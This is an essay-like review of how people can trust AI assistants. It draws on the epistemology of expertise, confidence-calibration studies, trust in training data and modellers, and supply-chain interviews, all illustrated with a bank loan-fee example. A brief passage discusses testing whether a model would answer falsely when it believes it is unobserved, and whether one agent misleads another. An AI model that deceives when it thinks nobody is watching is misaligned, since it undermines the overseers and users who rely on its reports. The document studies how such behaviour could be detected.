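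Hardwig concludes that people can have a second kind of good reason for a belief, which is good reason to think that someone else has evidence for it. For example, a patient may have no evidence that a drug works but have good reason to believe that her doctor does. In his view, the patient's belief that the drug works is then rational, even if she could never follow the studies. It is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a patient who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

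Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 99-author physics paper that reported 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. No single author could have done the experiment, and many could not have said how the team arrived at a given number.

According to Hardwig, a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or is protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments. The bank's customer has an obvious reason for such suspicion, because the bank earns the fee that its assistant describes.

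### How a novice can judge an expert

Hardwig called the layperson's trust "blind". Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can do better when two experts disagree, and considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Bias is often the easiest to detect. He cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies.

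Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence for whether to trust the expert. He argues that novices can sometimes check whether an expert's past answers were right, even though they seem unable to. A statement can be *esoteric* (beyond a novice's power to check) at one time and *exoteric* (open to anyone) at another. Only an astronomer can now say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. Similarly, a novice who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after an expert repairs it.

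Agreement is harder to use. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Goldman shows that the agreement of a second expert, Y, with a first, X, supports a claim *H* only if

P(Y believes *H*, given that X does and *H* is true) > P(Y believes *H*, given that X does and *H* is false)

Suppose the bank's customer asks two assistants whether her loan carries a fee, yes or no, and each is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 99.7% of the time, which is high enough for her to act without checking. If both read the same outdated contract through the same model, they will always agree, and their answer will still be right only 95% of the time.

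In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that these criteria pick out reliable experts but doubts that novices can apply them. Scientists depend on each other so heavily that only someone who knows the field can tell whether their agreement is independent enough to count. A well-prepared debater will also outshine a genuine expert who debates poorly. He thinks people use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so the criteria don't help someone who starts with the wrong sources.

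This is convincing for public disputes such as the one over climate change, where both sides have articulate speakers. It matters less for the repayment fee, which becomes exoteric when the bank takes the money. But Levy's point about debaters applies more strongly to language models. Goldman allowed that quick, smooth replies might be a weak sign of expertise, but a language model can produce them on nearly any subject, whether or not it is right, so they are no evidence of its expertise.

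### What an epistemic AI agent would have to show

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind and Google Research examine the problem for AI systems that may come to produce knowledge as well as pass it on. They define an *epistemic AI agent* as one that can pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and that actively shapes its information environment. Such an agent might run its own experiments, write news reports, or reorganise an archive, which affects what people can later find there. The bank's assistant barely qualifies, since a private answer about one loan changes little for anyone else, but the bank's customers could reasonably ask for the same three properties.

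The first is *demonstrable competence*. Marchal and colleagues want experts to agree on a minimum standard for each field and to test agents against it before wide release, including with questions designed to trip them up. A competent agent should distinguish established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal minority disputes it. The tests should also check whether an agent adapts to change over time. For example, an agent that learns there is a new pope should update what it says about the Catholic Church's positions. An agent that gets information from other agents should be able to judge whether they are reliable.

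The second is *falsifiability*. The agent should present its claims so that others can show them to be wrong. On request, it should supply an audit trail showing the evidence and tools it used, how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence, and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. To count as evidence of falsifiability, the trail must be one that an auditor can follow, and it must reflect how the agent reached its answer. Marchal and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning often does not reflect this, and hope that research into models' internal workings will one day let auditors check whether it does.

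The third is *epistemically virtuous behaviour*, which includes truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge, and readiness to revise a view. Testers could assess it by comparing an agent's stated confidence with its accuracy, and by checking whether the agent looks for facts that would prove it wrong. In groups of agents, they should also check whether one agent misleads another to get its way.

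### Whose goals, and what surrounds the agent

An agent could have all three properties and still leave its users worse off, so Marchal and colleagues also want agents to fit people's *epistemic goals*, or what they want to know and understand. These goals can conflict. A student may want a finished essay tonight but also want to learn to write one. An agent that serves the second goal might ask what the student thinks of the structure instead of writing the text. Societies also disagree, for instance about free speech, so Marchal and colleagues favour agreement on procedures as a minimum. They say AI-powered knowledge systems should be transparent, accountable, open to revision and not owned by a single entity.

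They concede that this can become paternalistic. The bank's customer wants one figure, and an assistant that made her work through compound interest first would serve a goal she does not have.

Marchal and colleagues also argue that any source's trustworthiness comes partly from the institutions around it, as peer review makes a scientist more credible. They propose signed *provenance records*, which would show who produced a piece of content, with what technology and on whose authority, and credentials that identify an agent's owner and model version. They also propose that libraries and universities maintain *knowledge sanctuaries*, protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge vetted by people. One reason is that agents learn from material other agents have written. In their example, an agent takes a fictional story about a company's collapse from social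 media and reports it as news, and other systems then spread the report.

A provenance record shows where a claim came from, but the claim may still be false, as Marchal and colleagues acknowledge. If only some publishers adopted such records, people could also use the absence of a record to cast doubt on honest work. For sanctuaries, someone has to decide what belongs in them, and standards of evidence and authority vary between cultures. The bank could apply the idea easily, though, by keeping one register of the contract terms in force, which staff approve and the assistant can read but not alter.

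### Virtue without belief

Some philosophers doubt that AI systems have beliefs, which makes it odd to call one intellectually humble. Marchal and colleagues respond that if an agent reliably behaves truthfully and admits what it doesn't know, it serves the same function for its users as an honest person, whatever its internal states.

A salesman who tells the truth only while his manager is listening is not honest, so one could object that honesty is a matter of motive. Customers care about his motive mainly because it helps them predict what he will say when the manager leaves. Testers can find out how a machine would behave unobserved without settling whether it has motives, but they would have to put it in situations where a false answer would be advantageous and nothing suggests a test.

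The functional answer therefore works as a definition, but it makes the evidence harder to obtain. Marchal and colleagues say that present models pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else. For example, a model may look up a citation because its training rewarded citations that exist. Such training does little to encourage accuracy on questions where the grader cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a novice most needs an honest source for those questions.

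### Can a novice use falsifiability?

In the philosophy of science, a claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be false. "The fee is 1%" is falsifiable however the assistant arrived at it. The audit trail is a separate requirement that helps mainly people who know what a sound trail looks like. The customer cannot judge whether an assistant gave the right weight to two conflicting documents. Marchal and colleagues themselves note that people faced with complex explanations may ignore them, or may trust a system more just because it gives an explanation.

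She can still benefit if a consumer organisation reads the trail and publishes what it finds. She then has good reasons to believe that the organisation has good reasons to believe the assistant, which adds a link to Hardwig's formula. Relying on the organisation extends her dependence rather than ending it, as Hardwig says of checking one expert by asking others.

She can also wait for the outcome, but this works only for some questions. If she asks whether to repay the loan or invest the money, she will see how her choice turned out but may never know how the other would have. A record of good advice on such questions is therefore much harder to establish than a record of correct answers about fees, and she should not rely on the fee record in its place.

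### Shared values and agreed procedures

Scientists face the same problem when they use foundation models to predict the shapes of proteins or to search for new materials. Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, ask whether such a model is a tool to rely on or a partner to trust. They use the philosopher Metzen's distinction between two kinds of trust in science. "Thick" trust follows Baier and rests on values that the scientist and the listener share. "Thin" trust follows Hawley and rests on a commitment to procedures that the scientific community accepts as a way of reaching objective claims. Passengers trust a pilot in the thin way, since the pilot need not feel goodwill towards them.

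Values enter science because researchers must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends partly on which mistake would be worse. A bank's AI assistant faces a similar choice when the bank's documents don't make clear whether there is a fee. It can say that there is no fee or that there may be one. The customer would prefer the warning, because being wrongly told there is no fee would cost her money, while a bank that wants to look cheap might prefer the other answer.

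Bruynseels and colleagues conclude that a model can earn neither thick nor thin trust, because it has no goodwill and cannot commit itself. They reserve thick trust for people and allow thin trust in organisations. For models they propose *thick reliance*, the expectation that the output is predictable, that the model embodies values that fit the user's, and that it follows the procedures of the field. In practice this is close to the virtue that Marchal and colleagues ask for. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to call such reliance trust.

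Of the two, trust based on procedures is easier to transfer to a model. An outsider can check whether laboratories have confirmed a model's predictions on proteins outside its training data, without considering the model's motives. But Bruynseels and colleagues point out that scientists can trace every result from a protein database to an experimental record, which they usually can't do with the output of a foundation model trained on the same records. Companies make models even more opaque when they keep their methods private, as Google DeepMind did for six months with the code of its protein model, AlphaFold3.

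### Does confidence track accuracy?

A modest source reports its confidence in its answers. This helps only if the reported confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and if the audience understands how it is expressed.

Language models tend to be overconfident. Moore's preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, though reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when it was presented as their own and when it was presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was the user's and as high as 60% when it was the model's. Overall, models were about as confident when wrong as when right. People judge their own accuracy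 better. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants got 66% of yes-or-no questions right and estimated 70%, a much smaller gap than that of any model with similar accuracy.

People are worse at judging a chatbot. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence indicator, sources or neither. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator.

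In eight interviews, people interpreted the confidence indicators differently, which may be one reason the indicators had so little effect. Some took "85% confidence" as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. In a survey of 1,000 American users, Warren and colleagues found that most verify answers at least sometimes, but mainly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources.

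*The Decision to Verify* gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, and used a browser extension to record which other sites they visited. Many accepted wrong answers. Some participants checked every answer and others none, and the decision to check depended mainly on the person, including how far they already trusted chatbots, and hardly on the answer. Participants accepted wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a warm manner. They received ten pence for each question they answered, so a mistake cost them little, and people with 400 euros at stake might take more care.

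Participants who consulted another AI system were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. This result probably overstates the value of a second chatbot, because the researchers had chosen the wrong answers in advance. Another system was therefore not especially likely to repeat them, which is the independence that Goldman requires. In ordinary use, two assistants may well make the same mistakes.

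*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that when the wording of a model's explanations matched the model's own confidence, people's confidence in its answers came closer to its accuracy, and they could better tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But if the model is overconfident, matching the wording to its confidence passes that overconfidence on to readers.

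### The clause, the label and the link

Suppose the bank's assistant answers: "The fee is 1%, under clause 7 of your agreement. I am sure of this." The customer can use the statement of confidence to decide whether to check the answer, and the cited clause to check it.

The first example concerns the assistant's stated confidence and uses the earlier stakes. The assistant is right 95% of the time overall. It says "sure" on 60% of its answers and is right on 99% of those, and it is right on 89% of the rest. A customer who skips the check only when the assistant says "sure" gains 14.60 euros per question on average, compared with 14 euros if she checks every answer. If the label is meaningless, so that "sure" answers are also right only 95% of the time, the same habit earns her 5 euros. Compared with checking every answer, relying on the label gains her 60 cents per question if it is accurate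 and loses her 9 euros if it is meaningless, so she should ignore it until someone has measured how often "sure" answers are right.

Now suppose the citation is a link that opens the clause, so that a check costs 1 euro of her time instead of 5.

| What the assistant adds to its answer | What the customer does | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reads the agreement every time | 14.00 euros |
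| A label that separates safer answers from riskier ones | Skips the check when it says "sure" | 14.60 euros |
| A label that carries no information | Skips the check when it says "sure" | 5.00 euros |
| A link that exposes every error | Reads the clause every time | 18.00 euros |
| A link that exposes 60% of errors | Reads the clause every time | 10.00 euros |

A link that exposes every error is worth far more to her than the informative label, but one that exposes less than 83% of errors is worth less. Reading clause 7 would expose a misread figure, but not an amendment the bank had since made, because the outdated text on the screen would still match the answer. To catch an amendment, she needs to see the date of the terms and any later changes, and she has to trust the bank to have kept them up to date.

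## Training data, model and modeller as separate objects of trust

A bank customer using an AI assistant can read the clause that sets her fee, but she cannot read the model's training data and rarely knows who chose it. *Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (McKenzie, Janowicz and Kessler, 2025) treats the training data, the model and the people who built it as three trustees, each with its own type of trust. The paper is about geography, and its trustor is an end-user who probably knows the subject but not the technology.

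### Three main types of trust, and three more

*Epistemic trust*, in this scheme, is trust in the training data. For example, global gazetteers, which are indexes of place names and their locations, are more complete and accurate for Western countries than for others, so a model trained on them will probably be better at finding a village in France than one in Chad. Data can also be less certain than they look. Researchers may measure soil nitrogen at random points and use a statistical method called kriging to estimate it for every square of a 5-metre grid. The estimates get worse with distance from the nearest sample, but if a model is trained on the finished grid, the training grid doesn't show which squares are doubtful.

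*Operational trust* is trust in the model, and it has two parts. *Technical trust* is the expectation that the model will be secure and do its tasks accurately and reliably. A model that predicts crop yields, for instance, has to give consistent results before anyone can plan a harvest with it. *Interpretive trust* is the expectation that the model picks out the right patterns in its data and produces results that represent the underlying knowledge. McKenzie and colleagues imagine a model trained only on social data from the United States and used to recommend privacy rules for Germany. Even if the data were correct and the software ran perfectly, the advice would probably not suit German norms.

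*Interpersonal trust* is trust in the modellers, who choose the data and the training objectives. McKenzie and colleagues focus mainly on the modellers' ethics. A model trained only on old American home insurance applications might recommend redlining to mortgage lenders, that is, refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, often because of their residents' race. Users have to trust that someone on the team would notice and prevent this.

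McKenzie and colleagues briefly add three more types of trust. People may trust models to respect social norms, or to comply with laws and institutional rules, which matters most in fields such as healthcare and finance. They also have to trust each other not to misuse model outputs, for example by spreading fake videos. Other users are clearly trustees, but a social norm is a standard that the trustor expects someone else to meet, so "trust in social norms" doesn't specify who is trusted.

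### How a gap in the data becomes an error of the model

In an earlier example, the bank's assistant was right about 99.5% of recent loans but only 77% of older ones. Suppose this is because company B fine-tuned the model on conversations that were nearly all about recent loans. A customer with an older loan sees only that the assistant got her fee wrong. If company B added enough conversations about older loans to raise accuracy on those loans to 97%, overall accuracy would rise from 95% to 99%. The customer would say the assistant had improved, although company B had corrected only the training data.

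People may miss a fault in the data even when they are looking at it. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen, Jang and Sundar built 12 versions of a prototype that classified facial expressions, and tested them on 769 people in three experiments. In some versions, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed no bias. They began to notice it when the system misclassified Black people's expressions, and then judged the system by those mistakes and ignored the training data. Black participants were more likely to see a problem, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. The researchers asked whether the *system* treated racial groups equally, so some participants may have seen the imbalance in the pictures without realising how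 it would affect the system.

When asked about bias in general, 74% of respondents in the survey reported in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) chose training data as a source, 58% algorithms, 56% insufficient human oversight and 43% developer practices. They evidently know that a system can go wrong in several places, but this does not tell them where a particular error came from.

*Elements of Trust in Maps* (Case, Prestby and Gartner, 2025) similarly divides trust in a map into trust in its function, in the mapmaker and in the shared body of geographic knowledge. It argues that if a map gets the basic shape of a country wrong, the fault clearly lies with the mapmaker and not with the shared knowledge. Readers can draw this conclusion because they know the shape from other maps, but the bank's customer has nothing similar to compare with company B's training conversations.

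Some faults appear only when someone compares many conversations. McKenzie and colleagues report that ChatGPT, when asked to name a city, almost always says Paris, whereas ten people would probably name ten cities. Paris is a good answer in any single conversation, but this lack of variety could have practical effects if every tourist in Vienna received the same list of sights.

### Whether anyone can trust data

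Data, like machines, cannot betray anyone. So on Baier's account, a user who says she trusts a dataset must mean that she relies on the data and trusts the people who collected them. Research on maps made by volunteers gives this some support. McKenzie and colleagues cite studies in which the contributors' reputation was a fundamental factor in whether the data seemed trustworthy.

The collectors' honesty and skill are evidence that their records are accurate, but whether the records suit a new purpose depends on the purpose. Much research on transport uses records from taxis and shared bicycles, because publishing the journeys of private cars would invade their owners' privacy. Even if the taxi companies recorded every trip honestly and accurately, a model trained on those records could be a poor guide to how a whole city travels, without anyone having betrayed its users.

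It is therefore clearer to say that we rely on the data for a task and trust the people who gathered or selected them. It is still useful to treat the data as a distinct object, because someone can inspect and correct them separately. "Epistemic trust" is an awkward name for the attitude towards the data, because the term usually means believing what a source says, and users of a foundation model seldom read any of its training data.

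### What users of closed models can see

A closed model is one that people can use only through its owner's service, without access to its internal settings. Users usually see neither its training data nor how it was trained. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before, although the index had changed many of its questions and added companies in between. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Publishing a model's settings does not ensure wider disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers that do so, averaged 30. IBM's score of 95 shows that such secrecy is avoidable.

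Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act requires a summary too. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, finds the early disclosures vague. OpenAI's summary, for example, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. The bank's customer could not tell from such a list whether the model had been trained on a loan agreement like hers.

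More importantly, Orr argues that even a full inventory of the data would not explain why they were included. Companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers but do not disclose how the crawlers select pages. Earlier research found that this selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. The modellers' decision about which pages to collect produces a gap in the data, and that gap produces errors in the model. Evidence about the modellers is therefore often evidence about the data, and evidence about the data is often evidence about the model.

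More information about training data can also lead people to trust a model without good reason. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a study in which people received different explanations of a discriminatory model. The longest explanation mostly repeated facts about the training data and gave no insight into possible bias. Participants who saw this kind of information agreed with the model and trusted it more, and only a minority called it unfair or biased.

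A user of a closed model can still suspect that the training data are skewed while thinking that the software is well built and that the company means well. But she has no separate evidence for each opinion, only the model's answers and the company's reputation. If the answers got worse, she would not know which opinion to revise.

### What the labels leave out

Each label pairs one object of trust with one main expectation: that the data are credible, that the model works, or that the modellers' ethics are acceptable to the user. In the bank example, these three pairs are only half of the possible combinations.

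| Locus | Is it accurate or skilled? | Whose interests does it serve? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Epistemic trust: do the conversations cover older loans? | No label: did sales staff who earned commission write them? |
| Model | Operational trust: does it read the fee table correctly? | No label: does it favour the insurance policy that pays the bank? |
| Modeller | No label: can company B find and correct a gap in its data? | Interpersonal trust: does company B care whether customers get fair advice? |

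McKenzie and colleagues discuss some of the matters that the three labels don't name. For example, they write that trust depends on developers' ability to find and reduce bias, and they ask who corrects a model's biases and under what political pressure. But a reader who used the labels as a checklist could easily approve company B's ethics without asking about its competence, which Manzini and colleagues treat as a separate condition.

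The scheme also has no place for the bank. McKenzie and colleagues observe that trusting a model is different from trusting the chatbot built on it, but they do not make the chatbot or its deployer a separate trustee. The bank chooses the contracts that the assistant searches, but these are not training data and the bank is not the modeller. If the assistant retrieves an old contract, the customer would get the wrong fee even if all three types of trust were fully justified.

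### The bowtie study

In *Ties of Trust*, Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025) list more objects of trust and also consider who is doing the trusting. One side of their "bowtie" model covers the trustor's demographics, ideologies, background and perceptions. The other covers four elements of the system: the scientific discipline behind it (here, AI and language models), the scientists, the product and the organisations involved. The knot in the middle is a study of how the two sides are related.

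The product was a tool that uses ChatGPT to analyse speeches from Greek election campaigns. Twenty-nine people tried a demonstration version and answered questionnaires, and the researchers then interviewed ten whose answers were especially revealing. About three quarters of the participants were university students, and all had some background in science or technology. The sample is small, and it is unusual because the researchers recruited through personal and academic networks.

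Participants first saw the topics that ChatGPT had found in the speeches, and could press a button to read a speech themselves. Twenty-seven of the 29 pressed it. Some doubted that ChatGPT could identify topics accurately and without bias, while others were curious. The two who did not press it found the analysis sufficient. Paraschou and colleagues conclude that people's actions depend primarily on how competent they expect the system to be, although their abstract gives past experience and familiarity as the main influences. Only two participants did not press the button, which is too few to show which influence matters most. Reading a speech took very little effort, so pressing the button need not mean that participants thought the tool incompetent.

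Participants next rated the accuracy of two charts about political polarisation on a scale from 1 to 5, then rated the second chart again. The researchers told them different things about who had checked the results.

| Group | First chart | Second chart | Second chart again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 participants | 2.86 (ChatGPT alone) | 3.50 (ChatGPT, another method) | 3.86 (validated by data journalists) |
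| 15 participants | 2.93 (ChatGPT alone) | 3.93 (validated by humans) | 3.93 (validated by data journalists) |

Paraschou and colleagues report that human involvement significantly increases trust, but the table supports a smaller effect than this suggests. The first group preferred the second chart by 0.64 points before anyone had mentioned human validation. The second group, which was told that people had checked the chart, preferred it by 1.00 points. Being told about the check therefore accounts for about 0.36 points, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size.

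Average ratings then fell from 3.9 to 3.76 and 3.17 on two further charts, which did not let participants open the speeches. Paraschou and colleagues attribute the fall to this lack of transparency, but it cannot explain why one chart scored so much lower than the other, since both lacked the text. A more likely reason is that several participants thought the tool had misjudged a politician's tone.

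### Overlapping attitudes and distinct faults

Paraschou and colleagues conclude that the elements of the system overlap too much to separate clearly. They had numerical data on only two elements, the discipline and the product, and found no significant difference in trust between them. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews. People who admired university researchers also admired public universities, and people who suspected data journalists of political bias suspected news organisations of it too. One participant would never give the tool full marks "because it's a piece of software". Case and colleagues cite a similar effect among rural Pennsylvanians, about half of whom changed how much they trusted a chart or map after learning which organisation had made it.

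Yet the same interviewees did distinguish between some trustees. They had no concerns about the data scientists, worried about the journalists' neutrality and thought highly of the political scientists. The interviewers had told them what each group contributed to the tool. People can apparently hold separate attitudes towards different contributors when they know who did what, but few users of a commercial chatbot know this.

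Some of the overlap is also reasonable, because the data, the model and the modeller affect each other. If company B admits that it left older loans out of its training conversations, the customer should think less of the data, expect more mistakes from the assistant and doubt company B's care.

Separating the data, the model and the modeller can therefore be useful for finding faults but work poorly in a questionnaire. If the bank asked its customers to rate all three, each rating might simply reflect their opinion of the bank. Its engineers still need the distinction, because adding conversations about older loans, changing the model and replacing company B are different repairs, and only some of them would correct the fee.

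## Trust between the organisations that build, sell and use a language model

Before a customer can use the bank's assistant, the bank has to choose company B, and company B has to choose company A's model. The people who make these choices know more about the technology than the customer does, but they seldom see all of it either. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who take part in such decisions for *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*.

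### The interviews

Balayn and colleagues spoke to 71 people across 12 private organisations for 30 to 60 minutes each, and for more than 60 hours in total. They started with their professional contacts, found others through them, and then looked for more people in roles that seemed important. For example, they recruited more user experience researchers after noticing that these researchers were often in conflict with engineers.

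To avoid influencing the answers, the interviewers began by asking about people's daily work, colleagues and suppliers rather than about trust in language models, and followed up when someone mentioned trust. They then labelled anything in the transcripts that was surprising or important, or that matched an item on a list from earlier research, such as who trusted whom, what they expected and what they could lose. They grouped the labels to look for patterns, then combined the patterns into themes.

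The sample is lopsided, with 48 of the 71 people coming from two companies that provide language models and only 19 from nine client organisations. Nobody who develops foundation models took part, so the sample includes no company like A. Some of the researchers worked for the same organisations as participants, or for related ones, and already knew them.

Interviews like these can show that a kind of trust exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is. Balayn and colleagues report that two thirds of the client organisations, about six out of nine, expressed distrust of language models. In some cases one person spoke for a whole company. They also found that people's reasons for trust fitted ability, benevolence and integrity. This is weak support for the 1995 model, because Balayn and colleagues had used those three qualities as labels from the start.

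### Who trusts whom, and with what

The trustors include end-users, client organisations and providers. A product manager at one client organisation wanted to know what employees would need in order to trust a tool for personnel questions, because those who didn't would ring the help desk instead. Clients in banking, insurance and pharmaceuticals worried about errors and their users' privacy. Providers have to trust their own product before they release it. An engineer at one provider described having to convince a product manager and then a governance board.

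The trustees are even more varied. People spoke of trusting the finished service, the model inside it, the training data, particular colleagues, or whole companies. Some trusted "AI" or science in general, without a particular task in mind, which conflicts with the view that trust always involves a task. Sellers also trust buyers. A provider's employee who helped clients try out unfinished products said there was no time to explain every limitation to the testers, so the provider trusted the client to do it.

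Applied to the bank, the relations might look like this:

| Trustor | Trustee | Expectation | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The assistant | It states the right fee | 400 euros |
| Bank | Company B | It reports changes to the model | Refunds and reputation |
| Company B | Company A's model | It follows the instructions that company B adds | The bank's custom |
| Company B | Bank | It uses the assistant only for the agreed purpose | Reputation |
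| Bank's product manager | Company B's testers | They have found the serious faults | The manager's job |

Participants' expectations depended on their role. Some engineers cared mainly about how fast the system answered, and some product managers about whether it might offend users. Governance staff asked whether the provider had treated its data labellers properly. Seven participants feared losing their jobs if others blamed them for a fault. One self-employed participant, who used a language model to write to clients, expected the large companies to blame the user if anything went wrong.

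Such fears could affect which product an organisation buys. An embarrassing answer from the assistant may do the bank little harm but end the career of the manager who recommended it. That manager has a reason to prefer a famous supplier, whose failures are easier to excuse, even if a less familiar supplier's product is more accurate.

### When trust in a supplier replaces trust in its product

Participants often trusted a product because they trusted the company that sold it, without considering the product separately. A consultant at one provider attributed much of its success with language models to clients' trust in the company. An engineer at a client organisation said the new product would have been hard to accept without a long relationship based on the provider's older software. A product manager at another client had doubts about this habit: "Maybe it should be a 'trust but verify'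 situation."

Suppose the bank has used company B's payment software for ten years. This is good evidence that company B honours its contracts and corrects its mistakes, but much weaker evidence about the assistant, because some of the assistant's errors come from a model that company A trained and company B cannot fully inspect. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, the bank's trust in the assistant is warranted only if company B would notice if the assistant became less accurate and would tell the bank.

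An organisation can also come to trust a service because other clients do, just as it can because it has long dealt with the supplier. Five product managers felt more comfortable with a service because they knew another organisation trusted it or its provider, or used language models at all. If ten banks adopt an assistant and each relies on the others having done so, the tenth adoption adds no more evidence than the thousandth follower of Goldman's guru, who believes whatever the guru says.

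Twelve participants were more demanding, and trusted a product only if they could trust both its technical properties and the organisations behind it. After a scandal at company B, a client who requires both would stop trusting even an excellent assistant. A client who accepts trust in the company as a substitute for trust in the technology might keep a poor assistant for years because the relationship is good.

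Surveys of the public, discussed below, show that people trust chatbots but distrust the companies that make them, which seems to contradict the interviews. One explanation is that people judge what they know less well by what they know better. The bank has dealt with company B for years but has never used the assistant, whereas a chatbot's user talks to it every day but has probably never dealt with anyone at the company.

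### Tests that everyone leaves to someone else

Balayn and colleagues found that people along the chain wrongly believed others had already dealt with a problem. A product manager at a provider said that people trust that a problem belongs to someone else "down the line", so nobody ever addresses it.

In the bank's case, company A might test its model's general abilities and leave banking tests to whoever adapts the model. Company B tests the assistant on questions about recent loans and expects the bank to test it on older contracts. The bank assumes that a product from a reliable supplier, built on a well-known model, needs no further tests. Each has some reason to trust the others, but nobody has tested the assistant on older loans.

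Suppose each of the three companies has an 80% chance of finding the fault if it looks, independently of the others. If all three look, the probability that they all miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If only one looks, the probability of missing it is 20%, and if none looks, it is 100%. The customer cannot tell these situations apart, because the same three companies are involved in each.

People also trusted tests that were out of date. An AI researcher at a provider said that some clients and product managers did not know how often the parts of a system change, so they did not reconsider their trust after an update. Three developers who did know this had instead come to distrust the service permanently. Ignorance can also cause unjustified distrust. One client rejected a service because of what the model might write, without understanding that a separate filter could block it.

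The chains in the study involved more than five organisations and at least 20 people, too many for anyone to examine them all. Balayn and colleagues therefore recommend informed trust between neighbours in the chain and "blind" but calibrated trust in anyone further away. The bank would examine company B closely and trust it to have examined company A. This is sensible, but it fails if company B has also relied on a good relationship instead of examining company A. The bank should therefore ask to see company B's test results for the model, since company B could give a general assurance without anyone having run the tests.

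### Relying on a supplier without trusting it

Thirteen employees of providers said they distrusted their employer because its language-model services were not ethical enough, but they stayed to keep their jobs. Six employees said that a provider might release a service it had less faith in because it expected a profit. A governance officer wanted the company to do more than the law required but accepted that it had to release products quickly or lose its clients.

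Balayn and colleagues describe some of these cases as trust in one thing, such as future profits, replacing trust in another. This stretches the word "trust" too far. A company that sells a product it believes to be flawed is acting on an incentive, and its expectation of profit gives nobody a reason to think better of the product.

Most of these examples concern employees and providers. The study has less direct evidence that *client* firms buy from suppliers they distrust, and it relies on earlier literature for the pressure of competition on such firms. A client might stay with a supplier it distrusts because switching is too expensive. Suppose company A keeps changing its model without warning, and the bank expects this to cost 200,000 euros a year in refunds and complaints. A product based on another model would halve that cost, but switching would cost a million euros. Over five years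 the bank would save only 500,000 euros, half the cost of switching, so it stays.

Someone who saw only the renewed contract might wrongly conclude that the bank trusts company A. Companies encourage this mistake when they cite the number of their clients as evidence that people trust them.

A contract can reduce how much the bank has to trust anyone. Balayn and colleagues suggest making the provider responsible for testing and correcting a system after its release, so that the client relies on this duty rather than on the model's quality. The bank might also demand notice of every change and the right to test a new version first. But it needs bargaining power to obtain such terms, and a bank that cannot easily switch providers has little. The interviewees did not discuss power directly, so Balayn and colleagues infer its influence from what they said. They add that powerful companies can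 also choose which favourable facts about themselves to publish.

### The public and the authorities

A bank can read a contract before signing it, but someone who applies for a loan may not know that software has scored the application. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public is subject to AI more than it uses it. People cannot refuse every system that affects them, so their distrust puts little commercial pressure on companies to improve.

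Knowles and Richards think this makes the 1995 model unsuitable for public trust. Members of the public lack the expertise to judge an AI system's qualities, could not keep up with so many systems, and often have no decision to make. They can instead trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution", the whole arrangement of rules for AI and bodies with the power to enforce them. Companies that make or use AI are subject to this institution, and trusting a company is different from trusting the institution.

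Knowles and Richards take their account of institutions from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. An institution needs signs that people can interpret, as patients recognise a doctor by a white coat. It needs norms, and visible penalties for those who break them. It also needs people who have enough power to impose the penalties and are themselves subject to checks. In 2021 they found all of these underdeveloped for AI. There were many statements of ethical principles, for example, but little agreement on what would count as breaking them.

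Under the proposed remedy, regulators and auditors would do the work that the public cannot. Developers would document each system in a form that expert auditors could compare with legal requirements. Decisions about particular systems would serve as precedents, as in case law. Officials and companies would announce when they had found and withdrawn a harmful system, because people who never hear of a penalty have no reason to trust the rules.

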